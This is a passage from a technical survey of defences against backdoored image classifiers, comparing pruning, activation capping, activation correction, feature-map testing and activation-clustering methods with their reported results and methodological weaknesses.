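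All channels in a layer share the same product over the earlier layers, so only their own weights matter when CLP compares them. It arranges each channel's weights as a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$ and prunes the channel if

$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these norms across the layer, and the defender picks $u$. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on TinyImageNet. Suppose 63 channels in a layer of 64 have a norm of 1 and the last has a norm of 5. With $u = 3$ the cut-off is about 2.6, so CLP prunes the last channel.

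This rule depends on backdoor channels being rare. At most a tenth of the channels in a layer can have norms more than three standard deviations above the mean, whatever the distribution. If 32 of the 64 channels had a norm of 5, the cut-off would rise to 9 and CLP would prune nothing.

To check that sensitive channels are the ones that respond to the trigger, Zheng and colleagues plotted each channel's bound against its trigger-activated change (TAC) for the BadNets network in which they had measured TAC. Most of the channels with extreme TAC also had an unusually high bound, but Zheng and colleagues give no correlation coefficient.

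On ResNet-18, CLP cut the average success rate of seven attacks on each dataset from 98.7% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5% to 1.9% on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on average, and the method took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Since CLP can prune only a small share of each layer, most of these backdoors apparently depended on a limited set of channels that could be removed with little loss of clean accuracy.

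The cut-off $u$ is a weak point of CLP. The best value for one VGG-16 network was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. A defender with no data also can't measure clean accuracy, so may not notice that CLP has pruned too much. The bound covers every possible change to the image, so a high value may reflect sensitivity to an ordinary pattern, or belong to a channel that later layers barely use.

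### Perturbing the neurons

Another way to measure sensitivity is to disturb the channels and observe the output. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied the weights of each neuron $k$ by $1 + \delta_k$ and its bias by $1 + \xi_k$, then searched for the small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increased the loss on clean images. This is similar to searching for an adversarial example, but it changes the network instead of the image.

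They tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean, one with a patch backdoor and one with a per-image trigger. The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one under perturbations of the same size. Most of the misclassified images got the target label, although none contained a trigger.

Poisoning had also left the patch network's training set unbalanced, with 7,250 images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. To rule out the imbalance as the cause, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data. Its error rate under perturbation was close to that of the ordinary clean network.

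Perturbing a unit's weights and bias can imitate a trigger by activating a unit that is normally inactive on clean images. Suppose the unit's weighted sum on a clean image is 2 and its bias is −2.2. The total is −0.2, so ReLU outputs zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% changes the total to 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48. The unit now activates and pushes the prediction towards the target label.

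Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for a set of neurons whose removal prevents this. Each neuron gets a mask value $m_k$ between 0 (pruned) and 1 (kept), and the defender solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the defender's clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $n$ is the number of neurons. The operator $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. The first term is the masked network's ordinary loss, the second is its loss under the worst perturbation of relative size up to $\epsilon$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The optimisation alternates between finding perturbations that raise the loss and masks that lower it. At the end,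 ANP prunes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

ANP can work with few images because it learns only 4,810 masks for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The table averages Wu and Wang's results over six attacks on CIFAR-10. Before any defense, the attacks had a mean success rate of 97.6%, and the backdoored models had a mean clean accuracy of 94.0%.

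| Clean images | Attack success, ANP | Clean accuracy, ANP | Attack success, Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 93.5% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 87.5% | 34.2% |

With 50 images, ANP still removed the backdoors, but it also cost 6.5 points of clean accuracy.

The number of pruned neurons roughly indicates how compact the backdoors were. Against the blended image, ANP pruned 233 neurons, about 5% of the total. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, pruning two of the 48 convolutional channels reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 0.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. When Wu and Wang restricted pruning to the same network's fully connected layer, ANP removed 150 of 512 units and clean accuracy fell by 6.9 points. They suggest that the neurons most related to a simple trigger tend to be in the early, convolutional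 layers. The backdoor had probably spread to more units by the fully connected layer.

How well ANP works depends on the strength of the perturbation. If it is too weak, backdoor neurons don't stand out, and if it is too strong, many ordinary neurons become sensitive too. Against the blended-image attack, a single search step with $\epsilon = 0.4$ reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%. With ten steps, the rate was still 31.3%, even though ANP pruned 296 neurons instead of 233.

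Clean networks also contain sensitive neurons, so ANP can damage a network that has no backdoor. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) applied ANP to a clean ResNet-18 in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, and accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points. With 100 clean images, ANP removed a patch backdoor but left clean accuracy at only 64.6%, far below what Wu and Wang reported with 50 images. Each group trained its own networks, and ANP's settings may not have suited both.

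Li and colleagues also found that ANP worked less well on faint triggers. With 1,000 clean images, it reduced attack success to 4.7% for a patch, but only to 33.5% for a faint checkerboard covering the whole image. They suggest that faint triggers change most neurons moderately, so removing a few is not enough.

### Capping activations

Pruning either removes a channel or leaves it unchanged, which is a problem when the clean task and the backdoor both use that channel. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2024) keeps every channel but limits how strongly each one can activate.

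They first compared activations in one clean ResNet-18 and several backdoored ones, all trained on CIFAR-10. In each network, they used Shap, a tool that estimates how much each part of a model contributes to its output, to find the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most on triggered images. They recorded these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable in the clean network, where they added the BadNets trigger for comparison, but in the backdoored networks the activations were much higher on the poisoned images.

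Because Shap selected neurons that mattered on triggered images, the comparison can't show how many neurons carry a backdoor or whether they also contribute to the clean task. But the comparison included an attack designed to make clean and poisoned images produce similar activations across a whole layer, and individual neurons still reacted differently to the two.

UNIT replaces each activation $F_k(x)$ with

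$$\hat{F}_k(x) = \min\big(F_k(x),\, c_k\big)$$

where $c_k$ is the neuron's cap. Suppose a shared channel averages 2 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones. A cap of 3 would reduce the trigger's effect from 6 to about 1 and leave most clean activations unchanged.

The caps are hard to choose. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule to every neuron in a network whose trigger gives images a sunny look. Caps at 3.5 standard deviations above each neuron's clean mean kept clean accuracy at 90% but left attack success at 20%. Caps at 1.5 standard deviations reduced attack success to 4% but also lowered clean accuracy to 40%.

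UNIT instead learns a separate cap for each neuron. It starts four standard deviations above the clean mean and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha \sum_k |c_k|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on clean images and the second term rewards lower caps. After each step, UNIT checks accuracy on clean images it has set aside. If accuracy has fallen by more than the defender allows, 2% by default, it halves $\alpha$, and otherwise it doubles it. On the network with the sunny trigger, this reduced attack success to 4.0% and kept clean accuracy at 91.6%.

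UNIT takes a network and some clean images, 5% of the training set in these experiments, and caps each neuron's activation. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced average attack success from 98.4% to 3.2%, while ANP reduced it to 27.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points with UNIT. The two methods differed most on triggers that imitate a reflection, where attack success was 6.6% after UNIT and 93.3% after ANP. UNIT also reduced the success of a patch backdoor in a vision transformer from 100% to 5.8%. Networks with no backdoor lost between 0.3 and 2.8 points of accuracy.

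Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that UNIT works less well against two recent attacks that keep the true labels of their poisoned samples. They think these triggers change activations too little for the caps to separate poisoned activations from clean ones. Capping activations would also not directly counter a trigger that works by lowering them.

### Shifting activations back

Li and colleagues also keep every channel, but try to reverse the trigger's effect. To do this, they first estimate the trigger with a separate detector. For each pair of classes, the detector searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify images from one class as the other. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor.

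They add the estimated trigger to clean images and compare the resulting activations with those from the same images without it. Then they transform each neuron's activation $z$ with

$$h(z) = \max\Big\{\min\Big\{\frac{z - \mu}{r},\, \omega\Big\},\, v\Big\}$$

The numbers $\mu$ and $r$ shift and rescale the activation, and $\omega$ and $v$ limit it from above and below. Li and colleagues chose them so that the distribution of activations on triggered images matches the distribution on clean images as closely as possible. They proved that, in a simplified model with two classes and one hidden layer, accuracy on triggered images rises steadily as the gap between the two distributions narrows.

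The method produces a corrected copy of the network, which the defender uses alongside the original. If the original assigns an image to any class other than the suspected target, the defender keeps that label. If it assigns the target class, the defender also runs the image through the corrected copy. A different label from the copy suggests that the image contains the trigger, and the defender uses that label instead.

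The method was especially good at recovering true labels. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 4.0% to 88.4% and cut attack success from 95.7% to 1.4%. With only ten clean images per class, robust accuracy was still 88.1%. Results were weaker for triggers that alter the whole picture more visibly. Robust accuracy was 62.5% for a blended image and 33.6% for a pattern of stripes, although the stripes produced the target label only 1.6% of the time.

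The correction can't help if the detector misses the backdoor, because the defender then uses the original network unchanged. False alarms also disproportionately affect the target class. For the patch backdoor, the method wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean images from that class. Overall clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because the target was one of ten classes, but such errors could matter if that class were "stop sign".

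The method adjusts neurons throughout the network, so its success is weak evidence of which ones carried the backdoor. Its success suggests that a trigger often leaves enough information about the original image for the network to classify it correctly.

### Later tests of the pruning methods

In 2025, Iwahana and colleagues retested CLP and ANP on ResNet-18 networks whose backdoors almost always worked before the defence. The table gives the attack success rates after each defence.

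| Attack | CLP, CIFAR-10 | CLP, GTSRB | CLP, TinyImageNet | ANP, CIFAR-10 | ANP, GTSRB | ANP, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 33.1% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Trojan (patch) | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Blended image | 30.5% | 99.4% | 9.5% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| WaNet (warp) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
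| Per-image trigger | 7.4% | 7.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 0.8% |
| Lira | 3.9% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 26.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 29.3% | 52.0% | 1.8% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 80.9% |

These results are much worse than the original ones. On TinyImageNet, CLP removed most of the backdoors but lowered average clean accuracy from 62.2% to 52.6%. ANP lowered it to 36.9% and still left most of the backdoors in place.

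CLP failed differently against WaNet on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell to 10.2%, about what a network would score if it gave every image the same label. The 100% attack success rate therefore probably means that CLP had destroyed the classifier, which then gave nearly every image the target label. Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.6% attack success and 94.1% clean accuracy for the same attack, dataset and architecture. Differences in how the two groups trained the networks or set the cut-off may explain the contrast.

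The two methods also failed on different backdoors. CLP removed the Trojan backdoor on all three datasets, while ANP barely affected it. ANP removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where CLP ruined the network. Evidently, perturbing a channel with large incoming weights does not always change the output, so neither kind of sensitivity reliably identifies the channels that carry a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues attribute the failures to poor agreement between such scores and TAC, which suggests that the correlation in Zheng and colleagues' plot does not hold for every network.

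### Invertible pruning masks

Dunnett and colleagues try to identify backdoor channels more reliably by testing how a network behaves when it keeps only those channels. Their method uses a pruning mask, which should remove the backdoor and preserve the clean task, and an inverse mask, which should do the opposite.

Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number $a$ determines which mask keeps the channel, and $s$ determines whether both do:

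$$a' = \sigma(k[a - 0.5]) + s\,\sigma(k[(1-a) - 0.5])$$

$$\bar{a}' = \sigma(k[(1-a) - 0.5]) + s\,\sigma(k[a - 0.5])$$

Here $a'$ is the channel's value in the mask and $\bar{a}'$ is its value in the inverse. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for very positive ones, and a larger $k$ makes the switch between them sharper. With a large $k$, a channel with $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ has values of about 1 and 0, so only the mask keeps it. With $a = 0.1$ and $s = 0$, only the inverse keeps it. With $s = 1$, both keep it, which allows the clean task and the backdoor to share most of the network.

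The defender needs the network and a few clean images, but not the trigger. The method first learns masks that separate out the channels needed only for the clean task. It then searches for a change to each clean image that makes the original network and the network with the inverse mask give the same wrong answer. Because the inverse mask removes channels important to the clean task, such a change is more likely to work through the backdoor. The method then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network classifies the changed images correctly, and repeats the search.

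In most tests, the network assigned the changed images to the target class more often than chance, and attack success after pruning was lower when more of them were assigned to it. This supports the idea that the search finds substitutes for the trigger.

The table compares the method's median results over the 288 combinations with those of ANP and FT-SAM, a strong fine-tuning defence. An "unrecovered" score of zero again means full recovery of the true labels.

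| Clean images per class | Measure | ANP | Invertible masks | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack success | 51.4% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| 2 | Unrecovered | 65.8 | 38.9 | 55.3 |
| 2 | Loss of clean accuracy | 0.0% | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| 10 | Attack success | 25.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | Unrecovered | 58.5 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| 10 | Loss of clean accuracy | 0.0% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| 100 | Attack success | 16.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
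| 100 | Unrecovered | 56.9 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
| 100 | Loss of clean accuracy | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |

Invertible masks removed far more backdoors than ANP but considerably reduced clean accuracy. ANP's median loss was zero, but this means less because it often left the backdoor working. The masks recovered more true labels than fine-tuning did when clean images were scarce. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better than the masks on all three measures.

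The masks were less effective against some attacks, including blended images and SSBA. Dunnett and colleagues adapted them to vision transformers by pruning individual token dimensions. With two clean images per class, attack success fell to 2.2% for a patch and 0.0% for a trigger that slightly reduces the number of colours in the image. It remained at 67.4% for a per-image trigger, and using 100 images per class made almost no difference.

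## Testing each feature map with images that disturb it

A defender can also disturb a channel by altering the image instead of the network. In *FMT* (Feature Map Testing), Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) alter clean images to change one feature map as much as possible, then count how many of the altered images the network misclassifies. They repeat this for every map and suspect the ones whose images cause the most errors. Huang and Bu (2024) revised the method in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor* and renamed it FMP.

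If a feature map detects the trigger, an image altered to activate that map strongly might have the same effect as the trigger. The defender then doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like or which class it targets.

### How the method works

Let $f_i(x)$ be feature map $i$ for a clean image $x$. The search starts from a copy $x'$ with a little random noise added and tries to increase the squared difference between the two maps:

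$$L_i(x') = \left\| f_i(x) - f_i(x') \right\|^2$$

It calculates how this quantity depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down, in the direction that increases it:

$$x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x'}\right)$$

It then limits the total change to each pixel to $\epsilon$ and keeps the pixel within the valid brightness range. Without the random noise, $x'$ would equal $x$ and the gradient would be zero, so the search would have no direction to move in.

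For the earlier filter with weights −1 and 1, which slides along a row of pixels, lowering and raising alternate pixels by $\epsilon$ changes the output before ReLU by $2\epsilon$ at every position. No other change within the limit has a larger effect, so the altered image is the original with faint stripes one pixel wide.

The 2023 version took several steps and recorded the network's accuracy on the altered images along the way. It then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the accuracies of all the maps and flagged the outliers. The 2024 version takes one step, with $\epsilon = 1/255$, a single brightness level in an ordinary digital image. It ranks the $N$ maps by accuracy and selects the lowest $N/64$, which would be 75 maps in a network with 4,800 channels, about the size of ResNet-18.

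The defender sets the weights of the selected maps to zero, adjusts their biases so that their output stays near zero, and fine-tunes the whole network on clean images. The selected share must be small, because accuracy on clean images fell to 65.57% when Huang and Bu pruned half the maps.

### Results against five attacks

Huang and colleagues tested the method on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The attacks used BadNets patches, blended images, a low-frequency trigger, SSBA and WaNet. Before any defence, the average attack success rate was between 97% and 99% on each dataset.

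The table gives averages over the five attacks. It includes two defences that earlier sections did not cover. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the network to imitate the attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 RA | CIFAR-100 ASR | CIFAR-100 RA | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
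| Fine-tuning | 53.78% | 43.67% | 40.23% | 40.35% | 58.10% | 41.03% |
| Fine-Pruning | 58.63% | 37.20% | 71.44% | 18.94% | 59.79% | 15.84% |
| CLP | 71.50% | 24.82% | 72.74% | 17.38% | 97.03% | 2.83% |
| ANP | 68.27% | 29.34% | 51.63% | 31.97% | 57.20% | 41.30% |
| Neural Cleanse | 38.18% | 54.92% | 1.39% | 54.54% | 2.69% | 83.64% |
| NAD | 22.06% | 70.48% | 32.27% | 44.43% | 54.55% | 44.00% |
| FMP | 2.86% | 87.40% | 0.25% | 60.20% | 0.32% | 89.44% |

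FMP had the lowest attack success and the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on CIFAR-10. On the other two, Neural Cleanse also removed nearly all the backdoors, but FMP's robust accuracy was about six points higher. FMP was also faster than every other defence except CLP.

Average clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 on GTSRB. Almost all of the GTSRB loss came from two attacks, the blended image and the low-frequency trigger. For these, accuracy dropped from about 98% to 90%, so the number of misread traffic signs rose about fivefold.

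The blended image was the hardest trigger for FMP to handle. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was still 6.44% after FMP, and robust accuracy was 74.43%, compared with at least 88% for the other four triggers. On CIFAR-100, FMP recovered the true labels of only 40.49% of blended images, although just 0.41% still got the target label.

The overlay covers the whole picture and may make it harder to recognise, so part of this loss may have nothing to do with the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for blended images stayed between 74% and 76% whether the attacker had poisoned 0.1% or 10% of the training data, which fits that explanation. The tables don't include the accuracy on the same images of a network trained without poisoned data, which would show how much of the loss comes from the overlay alone.

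The paper is inconsistent about how much clean data the defender had. The caption of the main results table gives 100% of the training set, while the description of the experiments gives 10%. For FMP on CIFAR-10, the correct figure is 10%, or about 5,000 images. A separate table lists results for different amounts of data, and its 10% row matches the main results exactly for all five attacks, while its 100% row does not.

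With 5% of the data instead of 10%, attack success stayed below 8% for every trigger, but the network lost more accuracy. For BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 91.67% to 86.57%. For the blended image, robust accuracy fell from 74.43% to 63.40%.

### How much did pruning contribute?

The results above are for networks that were both pruned and fine-tuned, so they don't isolate the effect of pruning. The CIFAR-10 results for fine-tuning alone give some indication of it.

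| Attack | ASR, fine-tuning alone | ASR, FMP | RA, fine-tuning alone | RA, FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 1.51% | 1.67% | 92.46% | 91.71% |
| Blended image | 95.63% | 6.44% | 4.16% | 74.43% |
| Low-frequency trigger | 77.89% | 1.90% | 20.67% | 90.52% |
| SSBA | 71.57% | 2.89% | 26.52% | 88.59% |
| WaNet (warp) | 22.30% | 1.38% | 74.53% | 92.16% |

Fine-tuning alone removed the BadNets backdoor slightly better than FMP did. It also cut the BadNets attack success rate to 1.38% on CIFAR-100 and 0.49% on GTSRB. FMP's success against BadNets is therefore no evidence that it found the feature maps that encode the trigger.

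For the other four attacks, by contrast, zeroing a small set of maps before fine-tuning made a large difference, especially for the blended image. The backdoor may have depended on those maps, or fine-tuning may have disrupted it while changing the remaining weights to repair the damage from zeroing. The second could happen even if none of the zeroed maps had carried the backdoor.

After Fine-Pruning, the blended-image attack still succeeded 96.84% of the time. This result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because removing maps that barely activate leaves little for fine-tuning to repair. FMP picks maps that cause errors when disturbed, so those maps probably matter more to the ordinary task.

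A better control would zero the same number of maps at random, then fine-tune in the same way. Another would zero maps chosen for their importance to clean images. If either worked as well as FMP, the search for backdoor maps would be unnecessary. Huang and Bu report neither test, though their appendix compares FMP with more defences.

### Ordinary maps can fail the test too

The method assumes that a map whose altered images cause many errors is likely to carry the backdoor. The same researchers' work on networks without backdoors gives a strong reason to doubt this. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of image search to these networks to find fragile maps that developers should repair.

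One of the networks tested was LeNet-5, a small model trained to read photographed house numbers. Its first layer has six feature maps. Each map's score is the relative loss of accuracy on images altered to disturb that map, so 0% means no loss and 100% means the network got every image wrong.

| Feature map | Score after 3 steps | Score after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.85% | 67.72% |
| 2 | 35.15% | 43.07% |
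| 3 | 3.45% | 3.91% |
| 4 | 48.26% | 62.81% |
| 5 | 32.90% | 41.09% |
| 6 | 56.68% | 66.39% |

The network had no backdoor, but a search for one would point mainly to maps 1 and 6. The six maps ranked in the same order at every number of steps tested, so the ranking isn't just noise. Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of vulnerability is an intrinsic property of trained networks.

If a network relies on a map to distinguish a 3 from an 8, disturbing that map will cause errors. FMP's score counts every wrong label alike, so it doesn't separate these errors from those caused by a backdoor. When Wu and Wang perturbed backdoored networks, most of the resulting errors went to the target label. Counting how often the network puts each map's images in one particular class might therefore be more informative than accuracy alone, although the images for an ordinary map could also fall mostly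 into one class.

The score also doesn't isolate the map it is meant to test, because an image altered to disturb one map disturbs many others throughout the network. Any of these maps could cause the wrong label. For example, faint stripes that strongly affect one edge filter will affect similar filters too.

An example in the 2023 *FMT* paper suggests that the suspected feature maps differ only slightly from the rest in this test. For most maps, the network correctly classified between 42% and 44% of the images altered to disturb that map. For two maps, the figure was below 41%, and these counted as outliers.

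The test may also miss some backdoor maps. Suppose a map that detects the trigger outputs zero on both a clean image and its slightly noisy copy. If the defender measures the map after ReLU, the gradient is zero, so the search cannot find a direction that activates the map. The altered image then contains only the initial noise, the network probably classifies it correctly, and the map looks safe.

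Measuring the map before ReLU avoids the zero gradient, but the detector may still output zero after ReLU. A trigger patch can change a pixel by up to 255 brightness levels, whereas FMP's final version changes it by one. Such a small change might raise a detector's weighted sum from −2 to −1.8, which ReLU would still turn into zero.

Map 3 in the house-number network may be a harmless example of this. Ordinary changes to the image altered its output about 10,000 times less than map 1's, measured by squared difference. Its low score probably means that the search could barely affect it, so the score is little help in predicting what the map would do if it were activated. Fine-Pruning would remove a map like this among the first, while FMP would flag it among the last.

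### Do the selected maps respond to the trigger?

Huang and colleagues checked their selections against the real triggers. They measured each map's trigger-activated change (TAC) and labelled the 10% of maps with the highest values as backdoor feature maps. They then calculated the share of these that each method had found, which they called coverage.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, coverage was 83.33% for their method, 43.18% for Fine-Pruning and 16.67% for CLP. Across all fifteen combinations of attack and dataset, their method's coverage ranged from 41.18% to 100% and always exceeded that of the other two. This is the best evidence that the altered images can identify maps that respond to the trigger, even if they also pick out fragile ordinary maps.

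However, the researchers may have scored the three methods on different layers, in which case the percentages aren't directly comparable. Of the fifteen coverage figures for their method, fourteen are multiples of 1/12, such as 83.33% (10/12). Fourteen of the fifteen for Fine-Pruning are multiples of 1/51, such as 31.37% (16/51). Twelve is about a tenth of the channels in a 128-channel layer, and 51 is about a tenth of those in a 512-channel layer.

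Coverage also doesn't reliably predict whether the backdoor disappears. Fine-Pruning found only 21.57% of the high-TAC maps for BadNets on GTSRB, yet attack success fell to 0.04%, probably mostly because of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, FMP's coverage was higher for the blended image than for the patch (66.67% against 50.00%), but it recovered far fewer true labels for the blended image.

### Comparisons by other researchers

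Large independent comparisons have so far left out FMP, so the evidence for it still comes from its own developers. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, tested sixteen defences against eight attacks, and Abad and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers and ran about 3,000 experiments, but neither group tested FMP. Iwahana and colleagues also left it out when they compared their method with five others that identify backdoor neurons.

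Replication should be feasible because the official code is on GitHub under the paper's title (retsuh-bqw, 2024) and builds on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that includes many of the same attacks and defences.

Rerunning the competing defences would also be worthwhile, because their results vary widely between studies. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) also tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. In one of its settings, attack success for the blended image fell to 13.34% on average, compared with 96.84% in Huang and colleagues' test. Clean accuracy was also about ten points lower, at 83.4%, so Fine-Pruning seems to have changed that network more. The size of FMP's lead over Fine-Pruning depends partly on how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose with Fine-Pruning.

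The 2023 paper gives conflicting results for ANP against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Its main table lists an attack success rate of 73.36% and robust accuracy of 26.16% after ANP, but its text gives 2.10% and 86.11%. If the text is right, ANP nearly matched FMP on this attack, and the table's average makes ANP look much worse than it was.

Huang and colleagues averaged their results over five runs but did not report the spread between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times and found that attack success varied widely for more than half the defences. They also found that defences often failed on larger datasets. NAD, for example, was among the better methods on CIFAR-100 but severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. The main FMP results cover only small images and a single architecture, so they don't show whether the method would work on ImageNet or on a vision transformer.

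Abad and colleagues also recommend testing every defence on networks with no backdoor, since many of the methods they tried reduced clean accuracy even on these networks. This matters for FMP because its final version has no test for whether a network is clean. It always zeroes the 1/64 of maps with the lowest accuracy, and in a clean network the ordinary task could depend on those maps.

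## The backdoor as a direction across many feature maps

Huang and Bu's test, like the pruning methods before it, gives each feature map its own score. This works only if some maps look unusual by themselves. A trigger may instead cause unremarkable changes in many maps that together form a pattern no clean image produces. To find such a pattern, researchers treat all the activations in a layer as one vector and study how the trigger moves it.

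### A two-channel example

Suppose a layer has two channels with average activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. The network outputs the target label if $a_1 - a_2$ is greater than 1. Otherwise it outputs "cat" if $a_1 + a_2$ is greater than 9, and "dog" if not. The trigger raises $a_1$ by 2 and lowers $a_2$ by 2.

| Image | Clean $(a_1, a_2)$ | Triggered $(a_1, a_2)$ | Sum, clean and triggered | Difference, clean | Difference, triggered |
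|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Dog 2 | (3, 4) | (5, 2) | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Cat 1 | (5, 6) | (7, 4) | 11 | −1 | 3 |
| Cat 2 | (7, 8) | (9, 6) | 15 | −1 | 3 |

Neither channel alone separates the triggered images from the clean ones, but the difference between the channels separates them perfectly. The first channel ranges from 1 to 7 on clean images and from 3 to 9 on triggered ones, and the second channel's ranges overlap just as much. The trigger moves every image in the direction (1, −1), into the region that the network assigns to the target label.

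Pruning works badly here. Silencing the first channel stops the backdoor, but the sums for the clean images drop to 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the network labels both cats as dogs. Silencing the second channel makes the network assign the target label to three of the four clean images. A defender who replaced each activation with the average of the two would remove the difference and keep the sum, and the network would label all eight images correctly.

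In real networks, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimate the direction from the average activation vectors of clean and triggered images:

$$d = \frac{\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

The direction $d$ is the signed trigger-activated change of every unit in the layer, scaled to length 1. One experiment used a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and moved the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$, just before the final layer. The average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger moves an image, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Moving activations towards real images of a class would probably have a similar effect, so this test doesn't show whether triggered images lie apart from real images of the target class.

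### Finding poisoned samples as a separate group

A defender who has the training data can check this directly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a network uses different features to give poisoned samples and real target images the same label. For example, it labels a real speed-limit sign using that sign's own features, while it gives a poisoned sample the same label using the features of a stop sign plus a sticker.

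Activation clustering trains a network on the suspect data and records every training image's activations in the last hidden layer. Then, for each class separately, it compresses the activations to fewer numbers and uses k-means to divide the images into two groups. K-means places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

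K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing their sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half while poisoned samples formed a smaller group. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the groups are. The slowest check is to train a new network without one group and then use it to classify that group. If the new network classifies most of the group's images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

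In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means separated poisoned samples from legitimate ones over 99% of the time. It works less well for subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the activations of poisoned and clean images do not separate well.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did detect single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, by looking for a direction instead of two groups. For each class, they subtract the average activation vector $\hat{R}$ from each image's vector $R(x_i)$ and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each image then gets an outlier score:

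$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Poisoned samples can score highly because they all lie far from the class average in the same direction, which increases the class's spread along that direction. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned plane images to the bird class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The lengths of the activation vectors overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images. The same analysis failed on the raw pixels, so the network had evidently amplified the trigger into a clear direction.

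They also proved that the method works if the gap between the two groups' averages is large enough:

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

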